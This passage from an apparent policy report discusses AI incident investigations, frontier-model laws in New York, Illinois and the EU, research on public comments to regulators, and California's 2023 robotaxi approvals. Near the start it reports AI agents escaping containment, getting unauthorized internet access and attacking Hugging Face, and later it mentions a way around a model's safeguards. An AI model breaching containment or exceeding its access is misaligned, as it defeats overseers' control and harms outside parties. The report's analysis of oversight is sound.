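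A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if companies would not agree to it. METR has asked for something similar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

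The criticism of the terms seems fair, but the review was still valuable because it gave the public a separate account of the agents' behaviour, written by people who had examined the records. OpenAI had engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but those findings appeared in OpenAI's own report. The review helps much less in judging whether OpenAI managed the risk competently, which is probably what a legislator would most want to know.

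The incident also makes assurances about containment less credible across the industry. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A developer that testifies that it tests dangerous abilities in a sealed environment should now expect questions about who has tried to breach it.

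### Laws that make assurances checkable

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies mainly on disclosure, like California's SB 53. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

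Penalties for false statements make an assurance somewhat more valuable, because they discourage companies that know their systems are unsafe from claiming otherwise. Like an oath, they don't correct a company that is sincerely mistaken. Incident reporting has a similar weakness, since a company can't report what it has not recognized. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the attack, and a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped it make the link sooner.

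Illinois SB 315 includes an independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, a provision that California's lawmakers considered and dropped. If OpenAI's framework had required staff to escalate any unauthorized internet access, an auditor in June could have asked for the May observations and found that nobody had told the right people. But such an audit measures a company against rules that the company wrote, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass. An auditor that the developer selects and pays would also have a reason to be lenient, as accountants do when they audit a client's books.

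The European Union has gone further towards independent evaluation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating risks that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model for these evaluations, including the source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

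The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. This takes the final decision about the pass mark away from the company, which none of GPT-5.6's outside evaluators could do. The power is new, and its value will depend on whether the Commission can hire people able to test the most advanced models.

The AI Act may also miss some of the most important models, because it mainly covers those that a company has put on the EU market and generally exempts research and testing before that point. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the Commission would probably have had no right to examine it.

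## Whose submissions change what regulators decide?

An accurate, well-supported submission can still change nothing. Most research on which submissions have an effect comes from federal rulemaking in the United States, because agencies publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule, and researchers can compare them. Very little of this research concerns AI, and the main study of AI comments covers what people sent to regulators but does not track whether it affected a decision.

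### What commenters send to AI regulators

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 dockets about AI, the public files that federal agencies keep on each proceeding. The dockets came from 10 agencies and included both requests for information and proposed rules. All of them led to some official response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments and used a language model to find the sources that each one cited. In a check against hand-labelled documents, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, but about a fifth of what it returned was wrong.

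Longer comments tend to cite more sources, so the researchers used a regression to compare types of commenter at equal length. The last column below multiplies the regression's ratios by its estimate for businesses, which is about four sources in a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95% confidence interval | Citations in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|---|
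| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | (reference group) | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |

Individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses, while civil society organizations and universities cited more than twice as many. The differences among the last four groups are small enough to be due to chance. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as the firms they commonly represent, and Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work between them. An official who compares a university's comment with a single company's may therefore underestimate the evidence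 the industry as a whole has filed.

The 38% figure covers only individuals who wrote at least two pages, so it doesn't show that ordinary people contribute little. The study dropped 10,452 shorter comments, of which individuals had written at least 8,327. Those short comments from individuals made up about 61% of everything the agencies received. An "individual" may also be an expert, such as a machine-learning researcher commenting on her own behalf.

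The researchers also removed near-identical comments. One form letter came from people in the animation industry, who wrote that AI companies had taken their work without consent and were selling it back to their clients. A letter from an animator who has lost clients is first-hand evidence about her income, even if a campaign supplied most of the wording, but a study of citations would score it zero because it cites no sources.

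Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what effect the citations had on regulators. Many of the dockets have not produced a regulation, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments. Their study can't show that well-referenced comments were more persuasive or that lay comments were less so.

### Do agencies change their rules in response?

The best-known evidence of an advantage for business is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and how the rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, more so when businesses sent a larger share of the comments. The Yackees found no similar movement towards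 other commenters.

In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied 22 EPA rules, all important enough for White House review. Each rule had attracted at least one mass comment campaign, in which an organization gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments. The study compared 1,049 of these campaigns with a sample of 417 comments that companies and organizations had written themselves.

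Where the EPA's written responses identified individual comments, the agency mentioned 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organizations' comments. But it mentioned the average organization's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. Balla and colleagues also checked whether the final rule had changed in the ways each submitter had requested, for example with a later deadline or a stricter limit. On average, the rule matched 42% of an organization's requests and 26% of a campaign's.

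That gap is hard to interpret. Regulated companies and their allies wrote 81% of the organizations' comments, while groups that wanted stricter rules ran 68% of the campaigns, so the EPA may have favoured either detailed comments or industry. In one of the three regressions, the gap was too uncertain to rule out chance. The scoring may also have put the campaigns at a disadvantage. Most made one general demand, such as "make the rule stricter", which the researchers compared with three separate aspects of the rule. Most rules changed in different directions on different aspects, so a general demand would often fail to match at least one change.

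An agency's answer to a comment is poor evidence that the comment influenced the decision, because agencies have to answer significant comments whether or not they agree with them. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues they did this to build a record they could defend in court. A final rule may therefore cite a developer's comments many times without adopting any of them.

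Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Rachel Topazian and colleagues, in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. This fits with the EPA's closer attention to organizations' comments. But the survey records what officials remember valuing, and most people would rather say they were persuaded by data than by pressure from a senator.

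### Why the results conflict

Some of these results are compatible. Business could win more often than anyone else and still lose most of the time, which would fit both the Yackees' findings and Love's. The studies also cover different agencies and decades. The Yackees measured the overall direction of a rule, while Love counted citations to comments.

The result in Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) is harder to reconcile. They argue that a whole rule is too large a unit of analysis, because commenters usually object to a particular deadline, threshold or reporting duty. They used a language model to help split 29 EPA rulemakings into 12,243 obligations and matched comments to each. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

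The association between comments and revision was weaker among obligations within the same rulemaking, and the data were consistent with no association at all, which weakens the case that comments influenced the revisions. A likely explanation is that contentious rulemakings attract more comments and also undergo more rewriting, for reasons that may include White House review or the threat of a lawsuit. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether the agency revised it. Most revisions affected obligations on which the software found no comments, though it may have missed some.

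Fan and Yao also separated changes of wording from changes that would make a company behave differently. Among obligations that drew five or more commenters and then changed, organizations had sent most of the comments on 87% of those that the EPA only reworded, but on 57% of those that it changed in substance. This is weak evidence against the theory that organized interests get the changes that matter, because only 15 obligations were in the reworded group and the researchers had to guess from a submission's title whether an organization had sent it. When they guessed by a stricter method, only four obligations had an organizational majority. The Yackees' finding is older but rests on firmer information about who was commenting.

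Wording changes seem easier to win than policy changes. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, but significantly less often when it asked for a different policy.

Even a perfect comparison of the proposed and final rules would miss influence that came before the proposal. Suppose an agency wants every frontier developer to run 1,000 tests for attempts by its models to escape human control. After a private meeting with developers, it proposes 200. The developers file comments supporting that number, and the final rule keeps it. A researcher comparing the two texts would conclude that the developers had no influence, although they had already persuaded the agency to drop 800 tests.

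A final rule can also match public comments without having been influenced by them. In 2015 the EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on its proposed Waters of the United States rule, and that 87.1% of them supported it. According to Balla and colleagues, about 90% of the comments came from mass campaigns, most of them organized by environmental groups. The EPA then finalized the rule, but it had proposed the rule itself and might well have finalized it with a tenth of the support. To isolate the effect of comments, a researcher would need to know what the agency would have done without them, which can't be tested on a real rule.

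### Can companies capture a regulator with information?

In a 2010 article, the law professor Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies dominate rulemaking through the volume of what they submit, without bribing or deceiving anyone. An agency risks losing in court if it overlooks an important point, but a commenter faces no penalty for sending too much. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can therefore file thousands of pages. The agency's staff spend months working through them, and groups with only one or two experts eventually give up. By the end, the agency is mostly arguing about issues the company chose to raise.

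Some evidence supports this account. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found a huge gap between individuals, who tended to send mass comments with little new information, and organized interests, which sent very long comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

Tran and colleagues find little support in AI comments for the idea that comments alone produce information capture, because businesses cited less than most other organizations. This counts against one version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm regulators with more scientific literature than anyone else can match. The low figure is also hard to reconcile with companies' own calls for "evidence-based" policy, which the researchers suspect are partly a delaying tactic.

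But the study isn't a full test of Wagner's argument, which is about volume. It compared comments of equal length, so its results don't reflect any tendency of companies to write more. It also counted only citations, so a company could describe twenty pages of its own test results without increasing its score. The researchers kept only the first attachment when a submission had several, which removed appended reports and research papers. And a company has less reason to overwhelm an agency with material when the agency has only asked for information, because there may never be a rule to challenge in court.

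The study also found that just over half of the commenters it examined for self-citation had cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of all such citations. These 38 included 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An agency that receives a comment with a hundred references should check how many independent sources they come from. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict the researchers' statement at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often.

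Businesses did stand out in citing their own unpublished work. About 64% of their self-citations went to preprints (papers released before peer review), although this is based on only 117 citations. Preprints were common everywhere, making up 42% of all citations to research. AI moves quickly, so an agency that refused to read preprints would miss much of the recent evidence. It would probably do better to ask whether anyone outside the organization that produced a result has repeated it.

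### Lobbying and invited testimony

Much of the contact between companies and governments never appears in a docket. Wagner and two colleagues later examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry had more than a hundred times as many recorded informal contacts with it as public interest groups did.

A second opportunity comes when the White House Office of Management and Budget reviews a draft rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Since an executive order of February 2025, the review also covers independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. If one of them wrote rules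 for frontier models, developers could make their case to the White House as well as in the docket.

Members of Congress can also submit comments, but their rank may not help them much. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2010 and 2022. The SEC responded more to higher-quality comments, but no more to committee chairs or majority-party members than to others. However, Kinnard measured responses by citations in the final rule, and Love's results suggest that agencies may cite comments only as a courtesy.

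AI lobbying has grown quickly. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to about $1.76 million over the same period. These figures don't measure how often companies succeed. They also omit much informal contact, such as a chief executive's dinner with a minister, which usually doesn't appear in lobbying reports.

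Who gets invited also matters. In 2023 the US Senate held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for more than 150 invited people, including the heads of several leading AI companies. Concerned members of the public could not attend without an invitation. When Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, 15 described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, and nine described them managing the information that officials receive. Such interviews can identify the kinds of influence that experts worry about, but can't measure how much each one affects policy.

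The clearest recent example of a submission that changed an AI decision is Amazon's private report of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. It led the Commerce Department to ban foreign users in June 2026. The report contained something officials could check, and thousands of public comments might never have had the same effect.

### How much weight should volume carry?

Lawyers often say that rulemaking is not a referendum. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021) argues that 50,000 identical comments usually add no more than one would, and that counting them is a terrible way to measure opinion. The Center for Progressive Reform replies that individual comments often include detailed reasons, and that people who borrow an advocacy group's wording still mean what they say. Companies also use other people's wording when they pay professionals to draft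 their comments.

Whether the number of objections matters depends on the question the agency is deciding. The fiftieth copy of a claim that a test is unsafe gives an engineer no new information about the test. But if a statute requires an agency to consider whether the public will accept a technology, the number of people who object is relevant, provided they are real and wrote the comments.

The volume of comments may sometimes change a decision for political reasons. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to let internet providers charge for faster delivery of some traffic. After a huge comment campaign against these "fast lanes", it adopted much stricter rules. According to an analysis cited by Balla and colleagues, the agency "capitulated to the demands" of the campaigns. But President Obama had also publicly called for stricter rules, so the change can't be attributed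 to the comments alone.

Three years later, under new leadership, the FCC proposed to repeal those rules and received more than 22 million comments. An investigation by New York's attorney general, published in 2021, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a pro-repeal campaign that produced 8.5 million comments in the names of real people, most of whom had never agreed to send one. A 19-year-old college student used software to file 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

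The fake comments made the total meaningless as a measure of opinion, but they didn't necessarily decide the outcome. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates and found about 800,000 distinct comments, 99.7% of which opposed the repeal. The FCC repealed the rules anyway and said it had considered the substance of comments rather than their number. That position makes a commission hard to mislead with large numbers of fake comments, but it also allows the commission to disregard large numbers of genuine ones.

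The 2017 fakes were fairly crude, and many repeated the same few sentences. Language models remove that weakness. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal. People who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

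In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality in the Los Angeles area, voted 7–5 against rules intended to shift homes away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the district's staff contacted some of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. These denials show that something went wrong, but not how many of the comments were unauthorized. They also don't show that the comments changed the outcome, since gas companies and other opponents had lobbied against the rules too.

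A regulator can estimate the rate of unauthorized comments with a larger random sample. If staff reached 200 of the supposed senders and 20 denied writing, the best estimate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. The real figure could be higher because staff can't reach senders who were invented, so they should also report how many supposed senders they failed to reach.

In June 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued the main official guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It encouraged agencies to consider grouping identical comments with software and blocking automated submissions with tests, and suggested that they flag computer-generated comments or store them separately. It also said that people whose names appear on comments they never sent should be able to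 ask the agency to remove the comment or the name.

The recommendations predate today's chatbots, and the advice on grouping comments is the most outdated. Tran and colleagues treated comments as near-duplicates if their text was more than 90% similar. That threshold worked well on form letters, but a model can easily write 20,000 comments that make the same argument and all fall below it. A model can also add references, so a long, well-cited comment is no longer good evidence of human effort. An agency can still check the references and the argument. If a comment under a false name correctly points out that a safety test omitted internet access, the agency should address that gap without counting the comment as one from a worried citizen.

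## What happened when California approved robotaxis over local objections?

On 10 August 2023, after about six and a half hours of public comment, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise was then mostly owned by General Motors.

SiliconANGLE (2023) cites a report that opponents at the meeting appeared to slightly outnumber supporters. Most written responses were supportive, with 38 in favour of Waymo's application, 39 in favour of Cruise's, and three critical of each. The commission did not base its decision on either count, and neither was a good sample of opinion. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, groups affiliated with the companies packed the auditorium in yellow "Safety for All" shirts. Two of the unions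 that spoke in favour had signed labour agreements with Cruise, while many other unions opposed the expansion. ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7* reports that blind and partially sighted people said the cars spared them harassment by human drivers.

The vote was mostly about fares. According to CPUC (2023), both companies could already run driverless cars throughout the city at any time if passengers rode free. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in some areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Removing the limits on fares gave both companies a reason to run many more cars. Cruise had permission for about 300 in the city, and its chief executive had told investors that San Francisco could handle several thousand.

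### What the companies had to show

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads, and where and when it may drive. The commission licenses the passenger service. In 2020 it set out the requirements for a driverless permit in a general order known as the Deployment Decision, and in 2023 it judged both companies against those requirements.

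CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's permit, lists what an applicant had to supply: a DMV permit, a statement that a representative car had operated on California roads for at least 30 days, a plan for getting passengers' consent to ride without a driver, and a Passenger Safety Plan. The safety plan had to describe how the company would reduce risks to passengers, respond to dangers such as a hostile person outside the car, help people find the right vehicle, and handle complaints. All of this had to work for disabled passengers too.

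The commission's staff checked whether each plan was complete and its strategies reasonable. They had no performance target to check the cars against, because in 2020 the commission had chosen to collect data instead of setting targets, saying it might revisit the question when the industry was more mature. A company could therefore qualify with a good description of its procedures, which is one of the harder kinds of assurance to check.

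The commission did look at crash records. It found that Waymo's driverless cars in California had been in no collisions that caused injuries. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* noted five collisions under Cruise's existing permit, also without injuries. The commission described both safety records as good.

### The city's evidence

In a January 2023 protest, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, and two other city bodies wrote that they did not oppose a commercial Waymo service. They wanted the commission to expand both services in steps, keep paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and create measures of readiness that the public could inspect before each expansion.

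The city's evidence grew while the applications were pending. In its protest against Cruise, the city listed 92 reports of unplanned stops between late May and the end of December 2022. In its May 2023 comments, it added 18 incidents in which firefighters reported in writing that driverless cars had interfered with their work. By 7 August, the fire department had 55 written reports, and the city had logged almost 600 street incidents of all kinds since June 2022. Most of the early reports concerned Cruise, but SFMTA told the commission that monthly reports about Waymo's driverless cars had increased sixfold in 2023.

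*San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) summarizes testimony from a 7 August meeting about emergency services, which at least four commissioners attended. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that robotaxis had blocked fire stations, forced engines to back out of streets, and driven into emergency scenes. Her deputy, Darius Luttropp, said that firefighters had to phone the company or talk to a remote operator through the car's window, and that most firefighters don't carry phones on calls. In a later sworn declaration, he explained that when a car runs over an empty hose, the hose can catch on the axle and sweep firefighters off their feet, and that a full hose can burst and cut off the water.

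At the same meeting, the companies gave their own figures for the first time, though the city had asked for them repeatedly. Cruise had sent staff to retrieve stopped cars 177 times, taking 14 minutes on average. *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) lists 58 retrievals for Waymo, with an average of 10 minutes. The companies used their own definition of "retrieval", and the count left out cars that remote staff managed to move. Cruise's chief executive later played down such incidents as 15-minute traffic delays, although Nicholson had already testified that a fire can double in size in one minute.

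The city could count only reported incidents, which weakened its evidence. In its slides for the meeting, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco noted that Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars had impeded emergency crews. The city therefore could not calculate a rate or say how many minutes the department had lost.

### How the commission answered

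The commission's staff ruled that the city's protests were improper and treated them as ordinary comments. Anyone may protest this type of application, but not purely on policy grounds or by trying to reopen an earlier commission order. The commission answered the city's comments but granted none of its main requests.

| What the city asked for or claimed | The commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Limit the area, hours and fleet size | The DMV had approved the area and hours, and the 2020 order required no gradual expansion |
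| Publish data on stops and emergency interference before approving more service | A separate rulemaking would deal with data |
| The cars' injury crash rate appeared higher than that of human drivers | The mileage was too small and the comparison too crude |
| Review the environmental effects first | It was too early, and the new services would produce the data needed |

Los Angeles asked for local control over the cars, and the commission replied that it had considered the idea in 2020 and would not delegate its authority.

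The commission formally found that unplanned stops created hazards for passengers and the public, and in the Cruise resolution it found the same of improper encounters with first responders. But it called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were too weak to change its conclusions, and it encouraged the city to help design better data collection. The commission had not previously required the companies to report these incidents, so it rejected the city's evidence partly because of a gap its own rules had left. A 55-item log was too incomplete to estimate a rate, but it was ample support for a modest condition, such as requiring each company to report every blocked emergency vehicle.

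The commission had a better argument on crash rates. The city's analysis of Cruise apparently relied on four injury crashes in about 790,000 miles. The rate is about five per million miles, but with so few crashes the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 13. A safety driver was present in three of the four crashes, and another vehicle or a cyclist hit the rear of the Cruise car in three. The city also compared urban driving with a national average that includes quiet rural roads.

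The same criticism applied to the commission's favourable findings. By the 3/*n* rule, even a million driverless miles without an injury would be compatible with a true rate of up to three injury crashes per million miles. The commission also accused the city of overlooking facts in the crash reports, but it seems to have overlooked one itself. It wrote that no reported Cruise incident had caused bodily harm to passengers or the public, yet its own appendix includes a June 2022 crash of a driverless Cruise car after which people in both vehicles were treated for allegedly minor injuries. Cruise may not have been at fault, because the other car was speeding and went straight ahead from a turning lane.

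Commission president Alice Reynolds said the decision had to rest on the data and evidence and "the proper scope of our authority". That scope was partly the commission's own choice. California law lets the commission do whatever is necessary and convenient in regulating passenger carriers, but in 2020 it chose to leave oversight of the cars' driving to the DMV. Staff could normally have decided Cruise's application themselves, but they sent it to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns. The commissioners then approved a resolution that dismissed policy objections as improper.

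Genevieve Shiroma cast the only vote against approval. She had presided over the 7 August meeting, and she asked her colleagues to wait until November so that the companies could explain exactly how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. Waiting would probably have affected passengers little, since both fleets could have kept offering free rides.

Commissioner John Reynolds, who had been a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, voted in favour. He had sat out votes on driverless cars during his first year back at the commission, and someone who helped write California's ethics law told Mission Local that he could legally take part. Reynolds complained that opponents relied on anecdotes and lacked rigour, but he conceded in the official press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare driverless cars with human drivers. If the data were missing, both sides were relying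 on forecasts, and the commission's procedure favoured the applicants by not requiring them to prove good performance.

### The Cruise crash and the incomplete account

On 17 August a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the two collided. The DMV opened an investigation and asked Cruise to halve its fleet to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed, eight days after the commission had refused to limit the fleet.

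The more serious crash came on 2 October. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

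Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order of 24 October, the company showed the department video only up to the first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. The department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had interfered. It also concluded that Cruise's staff never pointed out the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that managers had set out to deceive regulators.

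The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the commission's rules, losing the DMV permits automatically suspended Cruise's right to carry paying passengers. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide that week and recalled the software in 950 cars in November.

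Cruise received three penalties in 2024, totaling about $2.1 million. In June the commission approved a $112,500 settlement because a Cruise employee had left out the dragging when he described the crash by phone. In September Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, because its first written reports had also left out the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report intended to influence an investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which had reportedly spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business that December. The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing the permit did far more damage.

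Opponents can fairly cite the crash as proof that the August review missed something important. Cruise's safety plan included procedures for responding to incidents and handling the aftermath, and the commission found them complete and reasonable. But the commission could not tell from a plan how the software would classify an unusual collision, or whether managers would volunteer bad news. The city had not forecast this kind of crash either. It had mainly warned about cars stopping, blocking crews and manoeuvring dangerously near them.

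A "no" vote in August also probably wouldn't have prevented the injury. The car had no passengers, and Cruise could already run driverless cars downtown at that hour without charging fares. To keep the car off the street, the DMV would have had to restrict Cruise's driving permit.

### The court's ruling and Waymo's safety record

San Francisco asked the commission in September 2023 to reconsider both approvals, arguing that the evidentiary record was inadequate and that the commission had neglected its duty to protect the public as well as passengers. The city later sued, Wessling (2024) reported in *San Francisco files lawsuit to pump brakes on robotaxis*. By then Cruise's service was suspended, so the dispute was about Waymo.

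The California Court of Appeal upheld Waymo's permit in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a law firm's summary, explains that the state constitution gives the commission's findings a strong presumption of correctness. The judges would overturn them only if no reasonable person could have reached them, a standard that resembles the federal substantial-evidence test. They thought the commission had reasonably relied on the DMV, which knew far more about driverless cars. They also accepted that the small number of minor incidents supported the finding of a good safety record. According to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025), they rejected the crash rate San Francisco had calculated because it extrapolated from limited data and ignored differences between types of road.

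The judges also noted that nobody had challenged the 2020 order. That was the time to object to a system without performance targets, but no company was then running paid driverless cars in San Francisco, and the fire department had no incidents of blocked engines to report. Objectors to a new technology will often face this problem, because an agency can set the test for approval before anyone has seen how the technology fails.

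Later crash data favored Waymo. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human drivers' crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They adjusted for where Waymo drives. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries (95% confidence interval, 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be substantial. Waymo's cars also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

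Waymo employees wrote that paper, so the insurance institute's separate finding of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes is useful support. The two percentages measure different kinds of crash, so they should not be averaged. Kusano and colleagues used about 30 times the mileage of the city's 2023 analysis of Waymo and avoided the national average that the commission had criticized as a comparison. Their result makes the city's suggestion that Waymo had a higher injury crash rate than human drivers look wrong, at least for the service as it later developed. Cruise stopped before it had driven enough for anyone to make the same judgement.

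Federal investigators have found problems that crash rates did not reveal. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that December, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026. That month, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6.

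The school bus case closely resembles the fire engine case. The Austin district, a public body, used cameras on its buses to watch for one specific and dangerous mistake. If a car passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone, the mile still counts as safe in the company's record.

### Were the objectors right?

The fire department's main claim was that driverless cars were obstructing emergency crews and that the companies had no adequate way to prevent it. That claim was well supported in August 2023, and nothing in Waymo's later crash data contradicts it. A car that stalls outside a fire station may not hit anything, but it could make an engine late to an emergency several streets away. No robotaxi crash study would count any harm caused by that delay.

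Supporters of the approval made a different claim, that driverless cars would reduce injuries overall. For Waymo this now looks correct, and the Cruise crash doesn't refute it. If the state had kept Waymo out until every stopped car had been explained, human drivers would probably have hurt more people in the meantime. But the commission could have approved both companies on the condition that they report each time a car blocked an emergency vehicle and answer firefighters' calls within a set time. Those conditions would have been a small burden for a careful company, and they would have addressed the one harm that the city had documented well.

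The approval process also failed to distinguish between the two applicants. Both had complete plans, DMV permits and short records without a serious injury, and the commission described both records as good. Within three months one of them, Cruise, had lost its permit over unsafe cars and misrepresentation. The commission might have learned how open the companies were before a serious crash happened if it had checked their past disclosures. For example, it could have compared their reports with the fire department's for the same incidents. It is impossible to say whether Cruise would have failed such a test in July 2023.

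Six days before the vote, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog (2023) wrote to the commissioners that neither Cruise nor Waymo was giving the public the full picture. The warning about Cruise looks perceptive now, but because the group made the same accusation against both companies, a commissioner could not have used it to tell which was less candid.

### California's rules since 2023

The city later won some of what it asked for, mostly from other decision-makers. In November 2024, fifteen months after the vote, the commission adopted new reporting requirements that cover stopped vehicles. Governor Newsom had signed AB 1777 that September, with its main provisions taking effect in July 2026. The law lets police, who previously had no driver to ticket, issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also requires companies to staff an emergency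 phone line, fit their cars with a two-way voice link, and direct their fleets away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. These requirements directly address the complaints that Nicholson and Luttropp made in 2023.

The DMV also revised its rules, proposing the changes in April 2025 and adopting them in 2026. The new rules let the department restrict a company's fleet size or operating area without suspending the whole permit. In August 2023, it had needed Cruise's cooperation to shrink the company's fleet.

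A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that stalled cars were still a problem. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up. According to SFMTA (2026), the commission used a new rulemaking on driverless passenger service to ask companies and others how the stoppages had affected police, fire and other emergency services. The rulemaking was still open in August 2026.

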